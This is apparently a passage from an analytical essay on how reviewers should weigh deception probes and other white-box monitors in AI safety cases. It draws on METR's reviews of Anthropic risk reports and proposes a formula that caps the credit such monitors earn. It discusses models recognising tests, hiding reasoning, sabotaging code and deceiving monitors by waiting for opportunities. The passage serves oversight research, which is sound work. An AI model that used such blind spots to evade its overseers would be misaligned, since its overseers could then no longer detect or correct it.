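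The March review also shows how one doubt can affect several conclusions. Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe, and METR thought three of its arguments were weaker because they relied on the alignment assessment. METR also questioned how far one finding about hidden reasoning would generalise. Anthropic had tested the model on mathematics, and was optimistic about other subjects because it thought mathematics should benefit from such reasoning more than most. METR replied that a model deciding whether to cheat might need only a little reasoning and could benefit greatly from hiding it.

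Despite these doubts, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's first comments, and METR recommends that readers consult its review of the earlier version.

By October 2026, METR had a narrower basis for agreeing that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen examples, left out of the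 public version, that suggested Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

A safety conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities can hold even if every probe fails, but it weakens as models become more capable. It may also depend on an assumption about the network's structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as its first limitation that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. If that belief depends on what a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, a reviewer who gives the probes no weight may still be relying on a structural assumption.

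Reviewers have sometimes rejected an argument outright. METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. As METR had pointed out in March, five of them had at first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers when Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

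Readers often can't check such judgements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers would have the same difficulty with a deception probe whose activations are private.

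### A procedure for discounting

The procedure below combines Assurance 2.0, eliminative argumentation and METR's practice. Its numerical limits are conventions that reviewers would have to agree on.

1. **Find the load-bearing assumptions.** The reviewer applies the removal test to every assumption in the safety case, and sends the developer a checklist to bring out any that it left unstated.
2. **Restate the conclusion without each one.** If the company can accept the weaker conclusion that remains, the reviewer can stop there.
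3. **Grade the evidence by how closely it matches the deployed model.** Deception by the deployed model itself, which people discovered by other means, is the best test of a probe. Next come model organisms that a separate team has trained from the deployed weights. Results from other models can suggest what to test but earn no credit.
4. **Check whether layers of protection share an assumption.** If they do, the reviewer credits only the strongest of them.
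5. **Cap the credit.** Even a perfect test score should not earn more credit than the remaining doubt about the structure allows.

The reviewer should also ask whether the developer tuned the system against the tests, for example by adjusting the assistant until a probe stopped firing. METR recommended reserving some assessment methods that developers may never use to improve a model.

The cap follows from the same sum over two branches that gives the total risk. Let *p* be the chance that the deception takes a form that the probe can't detect, and *m* the share of other deception that it misses. The total share missed is

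*p + (1 − p)m*

Even if *m* is zero, the probe misses a share *p*, so it can reduce the risk by at most a factor of *1/p*. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the assumption about structure is wrong can claim at most a tenfold reduction, even if the probe has never missed a lie in testing.

The reviewer still needs a value for *p*. One way to get it is to count the kinds of deception the probe has been tested on, such as instructed lies, lies learned by imitation and lies that emerged because training rewarded them. Suppose the reviewer starts by treating every share of possible kinds that the probe could miss, from none to all, as equally likely. If the probe then detects all *k* kinds in the test, the chance that it misses the next kind is *1/(k + 2)*, by Laplace's rule of succession.

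| Kinds of deception tested, all detected | Chance of missing the next kind | Largest credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3-fold |
| 3 | 20% | 5-fold |
| 8 | 10% | 10-fold |
| 18 | 5% | 20-fold |

Thousands of transcripts from one kind of model organism count as only one kind tested. A developer would have to test about 141 kinds, more than anyone is likely to think of, to reduce the doubt to 0.7%, the level that Barrett and colleagues needed for each of their seven components.

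The rule assumes that the next kind of deception is drawn at random from the same collection as the kinds tested. Spontaneous deception may not belong to that collection, and testing more model organisms won't settle whether it does. A sensible convention is therefore to cap the credit at tenfold unless the probe has also detected real incidents. If there are no relevant tests, the probe should get no credit, because the twofold credit given by the formula comes entirely from the reviewer's starting assumption.

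### A strong and a weak submission

Suppose two companies each want to run a coding assistant unattended. Without protection, each assistant has a 5% chance of committing serious sabotage within a year, and the acceptable limit is 0.1%. These figures are invented.

The first company has tested its probe on eight kinds of deception, using model organisms that a separate team trained from the production weights. The probe detected every kind and missed 1% of individual lies. The company also isolates the assistant's code and has people review its changes. In tests on attacks that had got past the probe, these measures stopped nine out of ten. The company multiplies the two results and reports a risk of 0.005%.

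The reviewer accepts the figure for the outside measures, because they don't depend on how the network represents deception and the company tested them on the right cases. For the probe, *p* is 10% and *m* is 1%, so the share missed is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. The risk becomes

*5% × 0.109 × 0.1 ≈ 0.055%*

This is 11 times the company's figure but still within the limit. The reviewer also calculates that the risk without the probe is 0.5%. The approval therefore depends on the structural assumption, and it should lapse if the weights change or the probe fails a later test.

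The second company has a probe and a monitor built on a sparse autoencoder. Each missed 1% of lies in tests, so the company multiplies the two miss rates and reports a risk of 0.0005%, a tenth of the first company's figure. But it ran the tests on an earlier version of the assistant, using only lies the assistant was instructed to tell. For the current version, it cites papers that found directions for truthfulness in other models.

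Both monitors assume that deception is a linear direction, so the reviewer counts at most one of them as protection. Neither has been tested on the current weights, so neither counts yet, and the risk stays at 5%. If the company repeats its tests on the current version and gets the same results, the probe will have been tested on one kind of deception. The share missed will then be about 34%, and the risk 1.7%, which is still 17 times the limit. The reviewer should reject unattended use and explain that either a person must approve the assistant's changes or the company must add a layer of protection that works without the linear assumption.

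In both cases, the reviewer should examine the 5% as closely as the probe. Good evidence that the assistant isn't capable of serious sabotage could lower the risk more than any monitor, as it did in METR's October review.

### Whether discounting would backfire

If reviewers give white-box evidence so little credit, developers may stop offering it. A developer could reasonably spend its money on code review instead, and keep its interpretability results private in case a reviewer used them against it. That would be a serious loss if models keep getting better at recognising tests, because behavioural evidence would become less informative while fewer people were working on white-box methods.

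Reviewers can reduce this danger by discounting only claims of absence. If a probe flags deception and an investigation confirms it, the finding should count in full, and a company that reports and fixes the problem should not do worse than one that never looked. The cap also gives developers a reason to test more widely, since testing on eight kinds of deception instead of one lets them claim a tenfold reduction instead of a threefold one. Reviewers could also require some white-box tests regardless of how much credit they earn, as METR did when it asked for answers to its checklist.

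Even with these measures, a company that expects its probe to fail on a new kind of deception still has an incentive not to run the test. Reviewers could instead choose which kinds of deception to test, in keeping with *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify cleanly. Cotra concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. For a probe, that would mean giving investigators access to the activations and letting them try to make the assistant lie without the probe detecting it.

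A different objection is that behavioural evidence depends on assumptions that are just as untested. METR's main doubt about the alignment assessment in March, for example, was that the model might have recognised the tests and behaved better. Cotra similarly says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

The objection is correct, so reviewers should apply the same discount to behavioural evidence. They should count the kinds of situation in which the company tested the model, give no credit for tests on a different version, and ask how the conclusion would change if the model had recognised every test as a test. They should also allow for ordinary mistakes. When Anthropic told METR about methodological problems in one of its experiments, the correction made the model look slightly less dangerous, but METR became slightly more inclined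 to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Behavioural assumptions are easier than structural ones to check against records of real use, if the company looks at enough of those records. In its March review, METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%.

Behavioural and white-box evidence are most useful together when their assumptions can fail separately. If the assistant behaves well because it recognises a test, a probe may still detect that recognition. Someone may also notice that a report contradicts the log, even if the probe reads the wrong direction. But both kinds of evidence can fail together when an assistant is waiting for a better opportunity. It may tell no lies during a month's trial, so people find nothing wrong and the probe has nothing to detect. The reviewer then can't count the month as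 evidence from two independent sources, even if the probe works perfectly.
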